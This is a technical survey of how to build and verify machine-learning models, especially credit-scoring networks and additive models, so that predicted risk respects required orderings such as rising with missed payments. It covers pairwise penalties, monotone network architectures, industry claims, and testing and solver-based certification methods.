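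In 2022 Chen and Ye tried this on two public datasets. The first covers 30,000 credit card holders in Taiwan in 2005. The default rate rose as payment delays lengthened from zero to three months, then fell at four. An unconstrained additive model learned similar reversals, and its curve for the most recent month's payment delay fell after two months. Chen and Ye suspected that debt collectors or selective lending had distorted the data, but the dataset has no information to confirm this.

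The constrained model removed the reversals. Its AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter, was 79.2%, against 78.9% without constraints and 73.6% for logistic regression. The 0.3-point gain came from a single random split of the data, so it is not good evidence that constraints helped. The constrained curve was almost flat beyond two months, which they also considered wrong. The constraint prevented the predicted risk from falling but did not specify how much it should rise.

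The second dataset covers 120,969 borrowers. The unconstrained model's curves for late payments all rose, so a check of single features would have passed it. But the model penalized payments 30 to 59 days late more heavily than payments 60 to 89 days late. The pairwise penalty corrected this, and AUC stayed at 80.0%.

### When separate curves cannot hold a pairwise rule

The strong form of pairwise monotonicity is harder for an additive model to satisfy. Chen and Ye prove that if the curve for the more serious item levels off anywhere, the curve for the less serious one must be flat everywhere. For example, if a tenth felony adds nothing to the score, then no misdemeanour, not even the first, can add anything, because the strong form applies at any combination of counts.

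Their worked example uses the number of payments 60 or more days late and the number 30 to 59 days late. Nobody in the training data has one of each. The last column of the table adds a calculation from the same figures, with the counts recoded.

| 60+ days late | 30–59 days late | True risk | Separate curves | Recoded counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
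| 0 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Separate curves predict a higher risk for a borrower with one late payment of each kind than for a borrower with two of the more serious kind. Accuracy on the training data does not reveal this problem, because the curves fit all the available data perfectly.

Chen and Ye solve this by grouping such features into one joint function with its own penalty and keeping separate curves for the rest. This makes the model somewhat less transparent, since the reader has to interpret a surface instead of two curves.

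Recoding the counts can achieve the same thing more simply. The lender replaces the count of payments 30 to 59 days late with the count of all payments at least 30 days late, keeps the count of those at least 60 days late, and requires the risk to rise with both. Swapping a less serious late payment for a more serious one leaves the first count unchanged and raises the second, so it cannot lower the risk. In the example, this fits the same data and gives the missing case 0.40, a tie that the rule allows. Recoding also works for boosted trees, whose libraries accept a direction for each feature but have no setting for pairwise rules. However, it imposes the strong form, which would be too strict for comparing recent with old late payments.

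### Soft and hard constraints

The tree algorithm imposes a hard constraint, because it never produces a tree that breaks the rule. A penalty is a soft constraint that increases the training loss when the model breaks the rule, but only at the points where the software evaluates the penalty.

Chen and Ye argue that an additive model needs no separate certificate once the penalties fall to zero, provided the grid is fine enough and the curves are smooth. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) shows why that condition matters. It trained a network with a penalty at 200 points, checked it at 10,000, and found violations between the training points even though the penalty had fallen to zero.

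Monotonicity is easy to check for late payments because Chen and Ye capped these counts at eight. Each curve therefore has only nine values that matter, and a lender can compare them directly. A continuous feature such as the debt ratio needs a proper check of the trained model.

A small average penalty limits how common serious violations can be. Alif and Afrin (2026) show in *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation* that if the average penalty over a population of inputs is R, the share of those inputs with a slope wrong by more than τ is at most R/τ². For example, if the average penalty is 0.000001, at most 1% of inputs have a slope wrong by more than 0.01. The bound applies only to the population over which the penalty was averaged, so a small penalty on past applicants is little evidence about unusual new ones.

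They tested this on networks for federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Across six prediction tasks, unconstrained networks violated the expected orderings on 7% to 87% of possible inputs. In all 30 comparisons, penalizing violations at points from the whole range of possible inputs, as well as in the organisations' own data, left fewer violations across that range than penalizing the organisations' data alone, with equal AUC. When they pooled the data, as a single bank would, this advantage persisted on only three of the six tasks.

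The effect of a penalty also depends on which pairs it compares. Penalizing random pairs of real people, who differ in many features, either had little effect or reduced AUC. This penalizes the model for ranking someone with fewer missed payments as riskier, even when that person's much larger debts justify the ranking.

Alif and Afrin's most thorough method searched each model for violations and added them to the points where the penalty was applied. It kept violations below 0.2% of possible inputs, at 95% confidence for each model. Even so, they could certify only the networks that were monotone by construction, and none of the penalized ones. Laub, Pho and Wong also built the constraint into the network in their Actuarial Neural Additive Model (2025), an additive model for insurance described in Burning Cost's *does monotonicity constrained ebm actually work for insurance pricing* (2026).

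## Neural networks that are monotone by construction

A neural network passes an applicant's features through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function, the activation, to the total. Training adjusts the weights and biases to fit the data. If they can take any values, the output may fall as missed payments rise, and a training penalty only makes this less likely. To rule it out, a developer needs a design that cannot produce an ordering violation, whatever the weights.

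### Non-negative weights

*How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (2019) traces the oldest such design to Archer and Wang in 1993. It allows only weights of zero or more, together with an activation σ that never decreases. The biases can have either sign. One layer computes

h = σ(Wx + b), with every entry of W at least 0.

This network is monotone because each layer preserves order. If x ≤ x′, then Wx + b ≤ Wx′ + b in every unit, since the weights are non-negative. Since σ never decreases, h ≤ h′. The same argument applies to each later layer, so the output for x′ is at least as large as the output for x. The proof doesn't depend on the data, so the guarantee also covers applicants unlike anyone in the training set.

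Training adjusts each weight in small steps, which could take it below zero. The usual solution is to train an unrestricted number v and use |v|, v² or eᵛ as the weight. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) favours squares, because the absolute value has a corner at zero that slows training. The paper's monotonicity requirement is one of the few that follow from logic, because the probability that a patient has had an event by a given date can't fall as the date moves later.

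To guarantee that a network's output is monotone in an input, the restriction to positive weights has to start at the input. *MonoNet* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2019) leaves the first layers free and uses positive weights only from a chosen hidden layer onward, with the aim of making the hidden features easy to interpret. The output is monotone in each hidden feature, but a hidden feature can depend on missed payments in any way, so a lender that used this design would have no guarantee that the output is monotone in missed payments.

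### Why the score cannot level off

The most common activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It usually trains well, but combining it with non-negative weights has a serious limit, because the network is then always convex, however large it is. A convex function is one whose slope never decreases. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (Mikulincer and Reichman, 2024) gives a short proof. ReLU is convex, adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives another convex function, and so does applying ReLU to one. Each further missed payment must therefore add at least as much to the score as the one before.

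Default risk often behaves the other way, with the first missed payment mattering most. Take a risk that rises and then levels off, min(x, 1). At x = 0, 1 and 2 it equals 0, 1 and 1. A convex function's value at 1 can't exceed the average of its values at 0 and 2. So if a network is within e of the target at all three points,

1 − e ≤ ½(e + 1 + e),

which means that e is at least 0.25. More data or more units won't reduce this error. Mikulincer and Reichman's own example is the square root of x between 0 and 1, where an error of at least 1/8 remains.

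Models that predict default usually convert the network's output into a probability with an S-shaped curve, which levels off only as the probability approaches 100%. So once a convex network's output has started to rise, the predicted risk of default cannot level off at 30%.

For years the standard answer was to use S-shaped activations inside the network too. These remove the convexity limit but make training difficult. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) explain why in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*. An S-shaped unit such as the sigmoid outputs a number between 0 and 1. In an ordinary network, positive and negative weights partly cancel when the next unit sums these numbers. With non-negative weights nothing cancels, so the sum is often large and lands on the flat part of the next S-curve. There, a small change in a weight hardly affects the output, so the gradients used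 for training are close to zero. The network's output is also bounded, so it can't continue a rising trend beyond the range of the data.

### The reflected activation

A simpler repair keeps ReLU and adds its reflection, R(z) = −ReLU(−z), which equals z below zero and stays at zero above it. R never decreases, so the proof of monotonicity still works, but it bends the opposite way from ReLU. It gives the missing function directly:

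min(x, 1) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) = 1 + R(x − 1).

At x = 0.4 this is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and at x = 3 it is 1 − 0 = 1. In the last form, both weights are +1 and the other constants are biases.

A network with only reflected activations would have the opposite defect, since its slope could never increase. Using both types of activation removes both limits. For example, ReLU(R(αx) + 1) is 0 when x is below −1/α and 1 when x is above 0. As α grows, this function approaches a step, and sums of steps can approximate other increasing functions.

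Runje and Shankaranarayana built this idea into their constrained monotonic networks in 2023. They divide the units in each layer among ReLU, its reflection and a bounded, S-shaped version. *Data-driven particle dynamics* (2025), which uses the design in a physics simulation, writes one layer as

h = ρˢ(|Wᵀ|ₜ x + b).

Here ρˢ is the mixture of activations, and t lists a direction for each input. The layer uses |w| for an input that should raise the output, −|w| for one that should lower it, and the unrestricted w for one with no required direction. In the simulation, a particle's internal energy has to rise with its entropy and fall with its volume.

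The weakness is that the developer has to decide in advance how many units get each activation. The original proof that the design can approximate any monotone function also relied on the bounded activation and required more layers as the number of features grew. In practice a few layers worked well, which the theory didn't explain.

### Alternating activations

ReLU saturates on the left, meaning it levels off as its input becomes very negative, while its reflection saturates on the right. Sartor and colleagues prove that a network with non-negative weights and three hidden layers can exactly fit any monotone dataset (one with no ordering violations), provided that its non-decreasing activations saturate on alternating sides from one layer to the next. By fitting enough points, such a network can approximate any continuous monotone function on a bounded region as closely as desired, a property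 called universal approximation.

The proof builds the network one layer at a time. Sort past applicants by the risk the network should give them.

1. For any two applicants with different risks, the riskier one must be higher on at least one feature, or the data would violate the ordering. A straight boundary with non-negative coefficients can therefore separate them. Units in the first layer draw these boundaries.
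2. The second layer combines boundaries into regions. Each region contains one applicant and nobody riskier.
3. The third layer combines those regions into larger ones, each containing exactly the applicants at or above a certain risk.
4. The output layer starts from the lowest risk and adds an increment for each region an applicant falls in. The increments are never negative, so neither are the weights.

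The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, although training may not find them.

The same paper shows that a ReLU network with four layers of non-positive weights can approximate any monotone function, whereas one with non-negative weights can represent only convex functions. This is because two layers with non-positive weights and ReLU between them are equivalent to two layers with non-negative weights and the reflected activation. For example, the two minus signs in the formula 1 − ReLU(1 − x) can be read as weights of −1 in two successive layers with an ordinary ReLU between them, where the first layer reverses the order and the second restores it.

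For training, Sartor and colleagues go further and let each weight take either sign:

output = W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b,

where W⁺ keeps the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. The first term rises with x. In the second, σ(−x) falls as x rises, and the negative weights turn that fall into a rise. The sign of a weight no longer decides the direction of the effect. It only selects the activation, so the developer doesn't have to divide the units among activations, and the software can start from its usual random weights.

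Tests on networks 128 units wide measured how strongly the output responds to the weights (the gradient that training relies on). With non-negative weights and sigmoids, the average gradient was 0.0019 with four hidden layers and 0.00099 with ten. With non-negative weights and ReLU, it rose from 3.54 to 3,311 over the same increase in depth, which makes training unstable. With the new design, it rose from 0.010 to 1.259, which is more than a hundredfold increase but within a range that ordinary training can handle.

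Sartor and colleagues' design doesn't always give the best fit. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* compared it with a more flexible network, trained alongside a second network that helps keep the slope non-negative. The flexible network fitted better on average over ten runs, and a check on a dense grid found no monotonicity violations in any of them. But unlike Sartor and colleagues' design, it isn't guaranteed to be monotone.

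### Minimums and maximums

Joseph Sill's min-max network, from the late 1990s, avoids the convexity problem without any special activation. It puts linear functions with non-negative weights into groups, takes the largest value in each group, and then takes the smallest of those:

f(x) = minⱼ maxₖ (wⱼₖ · x + bⱼₖ), with every weight at least 0.

Taking a maximum or a minimum preserves the order, so f is monotone. The function min(x, 1) needs only two groups, one containing x and the other the constant 1. Sill proved that the design can approximate every monotone function on a bounded region.

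A min-max network is hard to train because its output for any one applicant equals the value of a single linear function. Training on that applicant adjusts only that function, so a function that never determines the output for any applicant is never adjusted. In 2024, Christian Igel replaced the maximum and minimum with smooth versions, so that every linear function has some effect on the output and can be trained.

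Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, introduced a relative of Sill's design, the Max-Monotone Network:

N(x) = minⱼ Nⱼ(gⱼ(x)), with g₀(x) = max(x₁, …, xₙ) and gⱼ(x) = maxₖ (Wⱼx + bⱼ)ₖ for j ≥ 1.

Each Nⱼ is a small network with one input and non-negative weights, and every Wⱼ is also non-negative. Sill takes the minimum of the group maximums directly, whereas this design first passes each maximum through a learned increasing curve. It also includes the plain maximum of all the inputs. Alavi and colleagues prove that the design is monotone and can approximate any continuous monotone function with bounded slopes on the unit cube.

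This network was built to prove that systems such as traffic networks never reach an unsafe state. In one test, a freeway with 1,000 sections counted as unsafe if the maximum traffic density across its sections went above 40. Credit features would first need a common scale, since taking the larger of a person's missed payments and debt ratio is meaningless when the two are measured differently. The paper's main benchmarks compare complete methods for proving safety, so they don't show whether this network would train better than other monotone networks on lending data.

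### Calibrated lattices

A calibrated lattice, which Maya Gupta and colleagues at Google described in 2016, is a look-up table with interpolation. First, an increasing curve rescales each ordered feature to between 0 and 1. This step is the calibration, and training learns the curves. The table then stores a value for every combination of lowest and highest settings, and the model interpolates between them. With two rescaled features u and v it is

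f(u, v) = (1−u)(1−v)θ₀₀ + u(1−v)θ₁₀ + (1−u)vθ₀₁ + uvθ₁₁.

Say that u stands for missed payments and v for debt, and that the table gives a risk of 0.05 when both are at their lowest, 0.20 when only missed payments are high, 0.15 when only debt is high and 0.60 when both are. An applicant halfway along both scales gets the average, 0.25. The slope in u is

(1−v)(θ₁₀ − θ₀₀) + v(θ₁₁ − θ₀₁),

a weighted average of two differences between table entries. If neither difference is negative, f can't fall as u rises. The training software therefore only has to keep certain entries in order, and a reviewer can confirm the guarantee by reading the table.

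The table has 2ᴰ entries for D features, so 10 features need 1,024 entries and 30 need more than a billion. Deep lattice networks, from 2017, avoid this by distributing the features among many small lattices and feeding the results into further layers. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* reports that companies have used them in production ranking systems. *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* argues that the interpolation is rigid and can give step-like relationships that are hard to explain.

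### Integrating a positive slope

A function rises if its slope is positive. Wehenkel and Louppe (2019), in *Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, use a network to model the slope and then integrate it:

F(x, z) = β(z) + ∫₀ˣ f(t, z) dt, with f > 0.

Here x is the ordered feature and z contains all the other features. The network f can have any weights, as long as its last step makes the output positive. Any smoothly increasing function is the integral of its slope, so this design can approximate any such function.

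The method is computationally heavy because each prediction requires evaluating f at many values of t, and steeper or more abrupt functions need more evaluations. The software also only approximates the integral, so the guarantee holds up to a numerical error. For example, a very crude rule might estimate the integral as x times the slope at the midpoint. If the true slope is 1 up to t = 1 and 0.1 afterwards, the estimate falls from 1.9 at x = 1.9 to 0.21 at x = 2.1, even though the true integral rises. Wehenkel and Louppe use a far more accurate rule, which makes such errors small but still possible.

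The formula also handles only one ordered feature. A lender with two, such as missed payments and debt, could add two integrals together, but then the effect of missed payments could not depend on debt. Wehenkel and Louppe designed the formula to model probability distributions, for which they need invertible functions of one variable.

### Bounding the slope

Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, let the network fall, but only so fast, and add enough upward slope to make up for it:

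f(x) = g(x) + λ Σ xᵢ, summing over the ordered features.

The network g has a slope between −λ and λ in every feature. Adding λ times each ordered feature to g gives a function f whose slope in each of those features lies between 0 and 2λ, so f is monotone in them. To keep g's slopes within this range, the software rescales the weights in each layer so that the product of the norms of the layers' weight matrices never exceeds λ.

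Nolte and colleagues limit the slope of g in each feature separately, which allows f to be flat in two ordered features at once. A common alternative, limiting the sum of the squared slopes to λ², would prevent this. With two ordered features, g could then have a slope of −λ in the first only if its slope in the second were zero. After the addition, f would be flat in the first feature but rise at a rate of λ in the second.

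Where the score levels off, g must fall at exactly the maximum rate, which is hard to achieve with ordinary activations. *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021), an earlier paper on the same design, notes that ReLU networks with weights limited in this way can't even fit the absolute value of x. The design therefore uses GroupSort, an activation that sorts the values in small groups of units without shrinking any slope. With it, the network can approximate any monotone function whose slopes stay below 2λ. If λ is too small, the model can't capture a sudden jump in risk at the first missed payment.

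The limit on slopes is useful in lending because it prevents two nearly identical applicants from getting very different scores. Nair and colleagues wanted this property for credit models. Nolte and colleagues built the design for particle physics, and the LHCb experiment at CERN used it in 2022 to decide in real time which proton collisions to keep. The physicists didn't want the software to discard an unusual collision just because nothing like it had appeared in the training simulations.

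### Ordering only some of the features

Most lenders would require predicted risk never to fall as missed payments rise, but would not set a direction for a feature such as the length of a loan. A model that is monotone in only some of its features is called partially monotone. To build one from a network with non-negative weights, the developer lets the first-layer weights on the unconstrained features take either sign and keeps all other weights non-negative, because a negative weight in a later layer could reverse the effect of a missed payment.

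This doesn't limit what the network can learn about the unordered features. A free weight on loan length z has the same effect as two non-negative weights, one on z and one on −z. If two applicants have different loan lengths, one is higher on z and the other on −z, so the ordering doesn't rank them. A network that can fit any monotone dataset can therefore fit any dataset that respects the ordering on missed payments alone. Loan length can change how much a missed payment raises the risk, but it can't make a missed payment lower the risk.

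Nolte and colleagues also enforce monotonicity only in the ordered features, by adding the linear term for those features alone. Wehenkel and Louppe's design needs no change because it already enforces monotonicity in only one feature.

Some features have a known relationship with risk that isn't monotone. The credit bureau Equifax found that UK borrowers who used about 10% of their credit card limit defaulted least. Equifax's *Explainable AI in Practice* (2020) splits the percentage used, u, into two features, min(u, 10) and max(u, 10). The model is monotone in each, with predicted risk falling as card use rises to 10% and increasing beyond that. The developer has to choose the turning point, which is then the same for everybody.

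For categories such as renting or owning a home, Equifax first fits a simple regression and ranks the categories by its estimates. The network must then keep that order for every applicant. This makes the explanations consistent, but the order comes from the data and need not reflect any prior belief about how the categories should rank.

### Depth and size

With no restriction on the weights, one hidden layer is enough to approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. Monotone networks need more. Mikulincer and Reichman studied networks with non-negative weights in which each unit outputs 1 if its total reaches zero and 0 otherwise. Suppose a lender wants these scores:

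| Missed payments | Overdrafts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The data contain no violation, since none of the first three borrowers dominates the last. But one hidden layer can't produce these scores. Any unit that is off for the first borrower and on for the last is also on for the second or the third. If the unit's weight on missed payments is at least as large as its weight on overdrafts, swapping the last borrower's overdraft for a second missed payment can't lower the unit's total, so the unit is on for the second borrower. Otherwise it is on for the third. The rise in score from the first borrower to the last therefore can't exceed the sum of the rises from the first to the second and from the first to the third, which are both zero. Mikulincer and Reichman use the last three rows, and including the first row extends the argument to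 networks that add a constant to the output.

"Size and Depth of Monotone Neural Networks: Interpolation and Approximation" (2022) proves that a network with threshold units and non-negative weights can approximate any continuous monotone function with three hidden layers and an output layer, however many features there are. The best earlier construction, by Daniels and Velikova in 2010, needed one more layer than the number of features. The paper leaves open whether two hidden layers are enough.

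Size is a bigger problem than depth. Mikulincer and Reichman's construction uses dn + 2n units to fit n past applicants with d features exactly, or 12,000 units for 1,000 applicants and ten features. Some datasets need at least n units in the first layer alone. A deep enough unrestricted network can fit n points with a number of units that grows only with the square root of n. They also prove that an unrestricted network of modest size can approximate some monotone functions for which a network with non-negative weights needs a number of units that grows exponentially with the number of features.

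That function comes from the theory of logic circuits, and nothing suggests that default risk resembles it. The proof also covers only networks in which every unit is monotone, so it doesn't apply to the designs of Nolte and colleagues or of Wehenkel and Louppe, whose inner networks can have weights of either sign.

There is a more encouraging result for networks that turn raw data into a smaller set of features, placing similar cases close together. Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, prove that if the groups of similar cases are ball-shaped, a monotone version can keep the same groups with at most twice as many features. A feature that both rises and falls can be split into a rising part and a falling part, and reversing the sign of the falling part makes both increase. The theorem counts only the output features, so the network itself may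 still have to be much larger.

Krasnov and colleagues also propose a new monotone version of the Kolmogorov-Arnold network, in which every connection has its own learned curve instead of a single weight. Each curve is defined by a list of coefficients, and each coefficient equals the previous one plus eʷ, where w can be any number. Because eʷ is always positive, the coefficients always increase, and so does the curve. A reviewer can plot the curve on any connection, though in a network with several layers no single curve shows the full effect of a feature.

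### Comparing the designs

In this table, "any monotone function" means that a large enough network can approximate any continuous monotone function on a bounded region.

| Design | Source of the guarantee | What it can represent | Difficulty in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights with ReLU | Signs of the weights | Convex functions only | Gradients grow very large in deep networks |
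| Non-negative weights with S-shaped activations | Signs of the weights | Any monotone function | Gradients become very small |
| Min-max network | Signs of the weights | Any monotone function | Many units may never learn, which smooth versions fix |
| Calibrated lattice | Order of the table entries | Any monotone function, if the table is fine enough | Table grows exponentially with the number of features |
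| Integrated slope | Positive slope, up to numerical error | Any smooth increasing function of one ordered feature | Many evaluations for each prediction |
| Bounded slope plus linear term | Limits on the size of the weights | Any monotone function with slopes up to 2λ | Needs a suitable λ and a special activation |
| Mixed activations | Signs of the weights | Any monotone function | Developer divides the units among activations |
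| Activation chosen by the sign of the weight | Form of each layer | Any monotone function | Works with standard starting weights |
| Max-Monotone Network | Signs of the weights | Any monotone function with bounded slopes | Little evidence outside safety proofs |

These designs often differ little in accuracy on real data. Sartor and colleagues compared most of them on public datasets. On one about loan defaults, accuracy ranged from 64.9% for the min-max network to 65.4% for their design and that of Nolte and colleagues. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records, the old method of non-negative weights and sigmoids reached 69.3%, and Sartor's design reached 69.5%.

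The gap was wider for heart disease prediction, where the min-max network scored 75%, lattices 86% and the new design 94%. The min-max network probably scored low largely because it is hard to train, since Krasnov and colleagues report 91.3% for a smooth version on the same task. This comparison is rough because the two papers may have divided the data differently. For a lender, these results suggest choosing a design that is easy to train and check, since extra expressiveness may bring little benefit.

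### What credit bureaus and score makers say they use

Equifax has made the most specific public claims. Equifax (2018) announced a patent on NeuroDecision, a neural-network credit scoring method, and said it had introduced the product to customers that March. Equifax's *NeuroDecision Technology and xAI for Credit Risk Management* (2023) describes the method as "a neural network with monotonic restrictions."

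In the 2020 presentation, Equifax calls a route from an input to the output a negative path if the product of the weights along it is negative. The slope of the output with respect to an input is a sum over all routes from that input, with each route's product multiplied by the slopes of the activations along it. Since the activation slopes are never negative, a network without negative paths is monotone. A route can still contain two negative weights, because their product is positive.

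Equifax removes negative paths with a penalty during training. Unlike Chen and Ye's penalty, it acts on the weights, so once no negative path is left, the network is guaranteed to be monotone for every possible applicant. The abstract of a patent application by Jordan, Joshua and Turner (2020), *Machine-Learning Techniques for Monotonic Neural Networks*, describes a similar approach that converts training under a monotonic constraint into an unconstrained problem.

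Equifax also tested NeuroDecision on consumer loans from Sabadell, a Spanish bank, under the Bank of Spain's supervision. Compared with logistic regression, NeuroDecision improved predictive power on later loans by 2.0%, and XGBoost with monotonicity constraints improved it by 2.6%. On these figures alone, a bank would have little reason to choose a neural network over constrained trees.

*Trusted AI*, a post on the website of the score maker FICO, describes a related method. Each unit has a polarity of +1 or −1, and weights must be positive between units with the same polarity and negative between units with opposite polarities. In FICO's example, the ratio of payment to balance affects the score through weights of −2.2 and −1.7, whose product is positive, so a higher ratio raises the score. Users can set an input's polarity to 0 to leave it unconstrained. The software re-estimates the hidden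 units' polarities after every round of training. FICO presents this as a capability it is bringing to market and doesn't claim that the standard FICO Score uses it.

In *machine learning techniques inform credit scores*, VantageScore, FICO's main competitor in the US, says only that it used machine learning to develop the VantageScore 4.0 scorecards for people whose credit files had not changed in six months. The product is still a set of scorecards, so the claim doesn't show that VantageScore uses a monotone neural network.

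*Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* also describes how lenders commonly summarize a borrower's history in features such as recent averages, maximums and counts, and feed them into a scorecard or, increasingly, constrained boosted trees. Each summary rises with the monthly figures behind it, so the whole process is already monotone. Points-based scorecards still dominate much of regulated lending.

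The same paper cites a 2024 patent, assigned to a credit bureau, for monotone networks that process the history month by month. The paper's own version keeps the highest value so far and a running average weighted towards recent months, and learns how to use both. On synthetic data, it reproduced most of the hand-made averages and counts almost perfectly, but was less accurate on the longest run of bad months. A lender that cares about such runs would have to add them as a separate feature, as it would for a scorecard.

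## Testing and proving that a finished model respects an ordering

Equifax says its scoring network is monotone by design, but the banks and regulators who rely on such a score usually didn't build the model and may never see its weights. They can still look for counterexamples if they can send cases to the model and read its outputs. Proving that there are none normally requires access to the model's weights or trees.

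### Random testing

In the simplest check, an auditor makes one ordered feature of a case worse, changing nothing else, and compares the model's outputs before and after. If an applicant's predicted risk falls when the auditor adds a missed payment, the two cases are a counterexample to monotonicity.

If every pair passes, the auditor can only say that violations are rare. Suppose that a share p of all the pairs the auditor might have drawn are violations. The chance that n independent draws miss all of them is

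(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model violates the ordering on 0.1% of pairs, the chance of finding no violations in 3,000 randomly sampled pairs is just under 5%. An auditor who finds none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, the limit after n pairs with no violations is 3/n, so lowering it to one in a million takes about three million pairs.

A violation rate just under 0.1% would still mean almost 1,000 violations in a million pairs, and the test can't show that any particular applicant's score respects the ordering. The limit also applies only to the population the auditor sampled.

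Whether a test finds a violation also depends on how much the auditor changes the feature. Suppose an applicant's predicted risk is 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 at zero, one, two and three missed payments. Of the six comparisons, only the one between one and two missed payments shows the violation. For a count like this, the auditor can compute the applicant's whole individual curve with a few queries. If the curves of 3,000 randomly chosen applicants never fall, then with the same confidence fewer than about 0.1% of applicants have any violation in that feature.

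Random tests easily miss rare violations. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) tested each of its rules with 5,000 random cases and repeated the whole test ten times. For one rule on a neural network, the tests found an average of 0.5 violations per run, so at least five of the ten runs found none.

### Searching with a stand-in model

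If one pair in 100,000 violates the ordering, a random sample of 3,000 pairs has a 3% chance of including a violation. A directed search does better because it uses the model's earlier outputs to choose pairs where the output might decrease.

Sharma and Wehrheim developed a search of this kind, called verification-based testing, for models that the tester can only query. It works as follows.

1. Send the model a set of cases, mostly random, and record its answers.
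2. Fit a decision tree to those answers. The tree is a stand-in for the model.
3. Translate the tree into logical formulas for two cases. Add the conditions that the second case is at least as high on the ordered features, equal on the rest, and gets a lower output. Give all this to a solver, a program that either finds values meeting every condition or proves that none exist.
4. Try the solver's pair on the real model. If the real outputs are also in the wrong order, the search has found a counterexample.
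5. If not, get more pairs from the solver by forbidding the values it has just used, or by reversing one of the yes-or-no conditions that led to them, and try those.
6. If they all fail, add the real model's answers to the data, refit the tree and start again.

In the toy loan example from the first section, the solver returns the applicant whose predicted loan drops when the contract length goes from 9 to 10. If the tester forbids a length of 9, the solver returns the same applicant with a length of 8, and then 7 if 8 is also forbidden.

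The method raises no false alarms, because it reports only pairs that the real model gets in the wrong order. But the search can end too soon, since it stops when the solver proves that the tree is monotone, which doesn't guarantee that the real model is monotone.

Sharma and Wehrheim trained nine types of model on ten public datasets, then compared this search, called verification-based testing, with two kinds of random testing on the resulting 90 models. All three methods had a limit of about 1,000 test pairs. Verification-based testing found violations in 68 models. Adaptive random testing, which picks each new pair to be as different as possible from the earlier ones, found them in 58. Property-based testing, in which a standard software tool generates cases to check against a rule, found them in 42.

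The two random methods also caught nine models that the directed search missed. All nine came from two datasets on which the models were very inaccurate, and the tree probably approximated them poorly. An auditor with enough time should run both kinds of test.

Ten of the 90 were LightGBM models trained with monotonicity constraints, and the directed search found violations in two of them. The random methods found none. The violations are surprising because LightGBM's constrained trees are monotone by construction if the software works correctly. The cause may have been a fault in the version available in 2020, or a feature that the constraint didn't fully cover. Either way, the result is a good reason to test models even when they are designed to be monotone.

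At least 75 of the 80 models without constraints had a violation. The true number could be higher, since the tests compared predicted classes and not the scores behind them.

### Rules over several runs

Checking monotonicity takes two runs of the model, because a violation appears only when two outputs are compared. Computer scientists use the term "k-safety property" for a rule that takes k runs to check. "Refuse anybody with no income" has k = 1, and an ordinary monotonicity rule has k = 2.

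Christakis and colleagues designed a small language, Nomos, for writing such rules. A rule has a condition on the inputs, some code that runs the model, and a condition on the outputs. Their rule for felonies takes a defendant, makes a copy with one to ten more felonies, and requires the new total to be at most 20 so that the case stays plausible. It then runs the model on both versions and requires the copy's risk level to be at least as high as the original's.

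The software generates a test program from each rule. The program draws cases, changes them, discards those that break the input condition and records every violation of the rule. The starting cases can come from real data or from a fuzzer, a tool that automatically produces many varied inputs.

The rules can cover more than a single feature. Under one rule, a model that correctly reads a blurred picture of a digit should also correctly read the sharp original. Another rule covers a computer game in which a model lands a spacecraft on the moon. Lowering the ground gives the craft more time to land, so the model should win at least as often. Because luck also affects the game, checking this rule involves playing ten times from each starting position and comparing the number of wins, so this property has k = 20.

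Christakis and colleagues wrote 30 rules for models of several kinds and found violations of 24. Four of the other six held because the models hardly ever used the feature in question. Passing an ordering test is therefore weak evidence that a model uses a feature sensibly. An auditor should also record how often changing the feature changes the output.

### Proof with a solver

An auditor who has a network's weights can give the solver the network itself instead of a stand-in. Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, describe how to do this for networks with ReLU activations. If a unit's total is y and its output is z, two conditions describe the unit exactly:

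if y > 0 then z = y, and if y ≤ 0 then z = 0.

The rest of the network only adds and multiplies by fixed weights, which the solver can handle directly. The auditor encodes two copies of the network, one for each case, and constrains their inputs to follow the ordering. The last condition is f(x) > f(x′), where x′ is the case that should score at least as high. If the solver finds values that meet these conditions, they are a counterexample. A proof that none exist certifies that the model respects the ordering over the stated range of inputs. If there are several ordered features, the auditor can check them one at a time.

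A mixed-integer program, which is an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, does the same job with a variable a for each unit that is either 0 or 1. If y always lies between L and U, with L below zero and U above it, the conditions are

z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z ≤ y − L(1 − a), z ≤ Ua.

Setting a = 1 forces z = y, and a = 0 forces z = 0. The program then maximizes f(x) − f(x′). If the maximum is zero, the model is monotone on the range; otherwise the maximum is the size of the worst violation. Such programs also keep an upper limit on the answer as they run, so an auditor who has to stop early may still be able to say that no violation exceeds, for example, 0.01.

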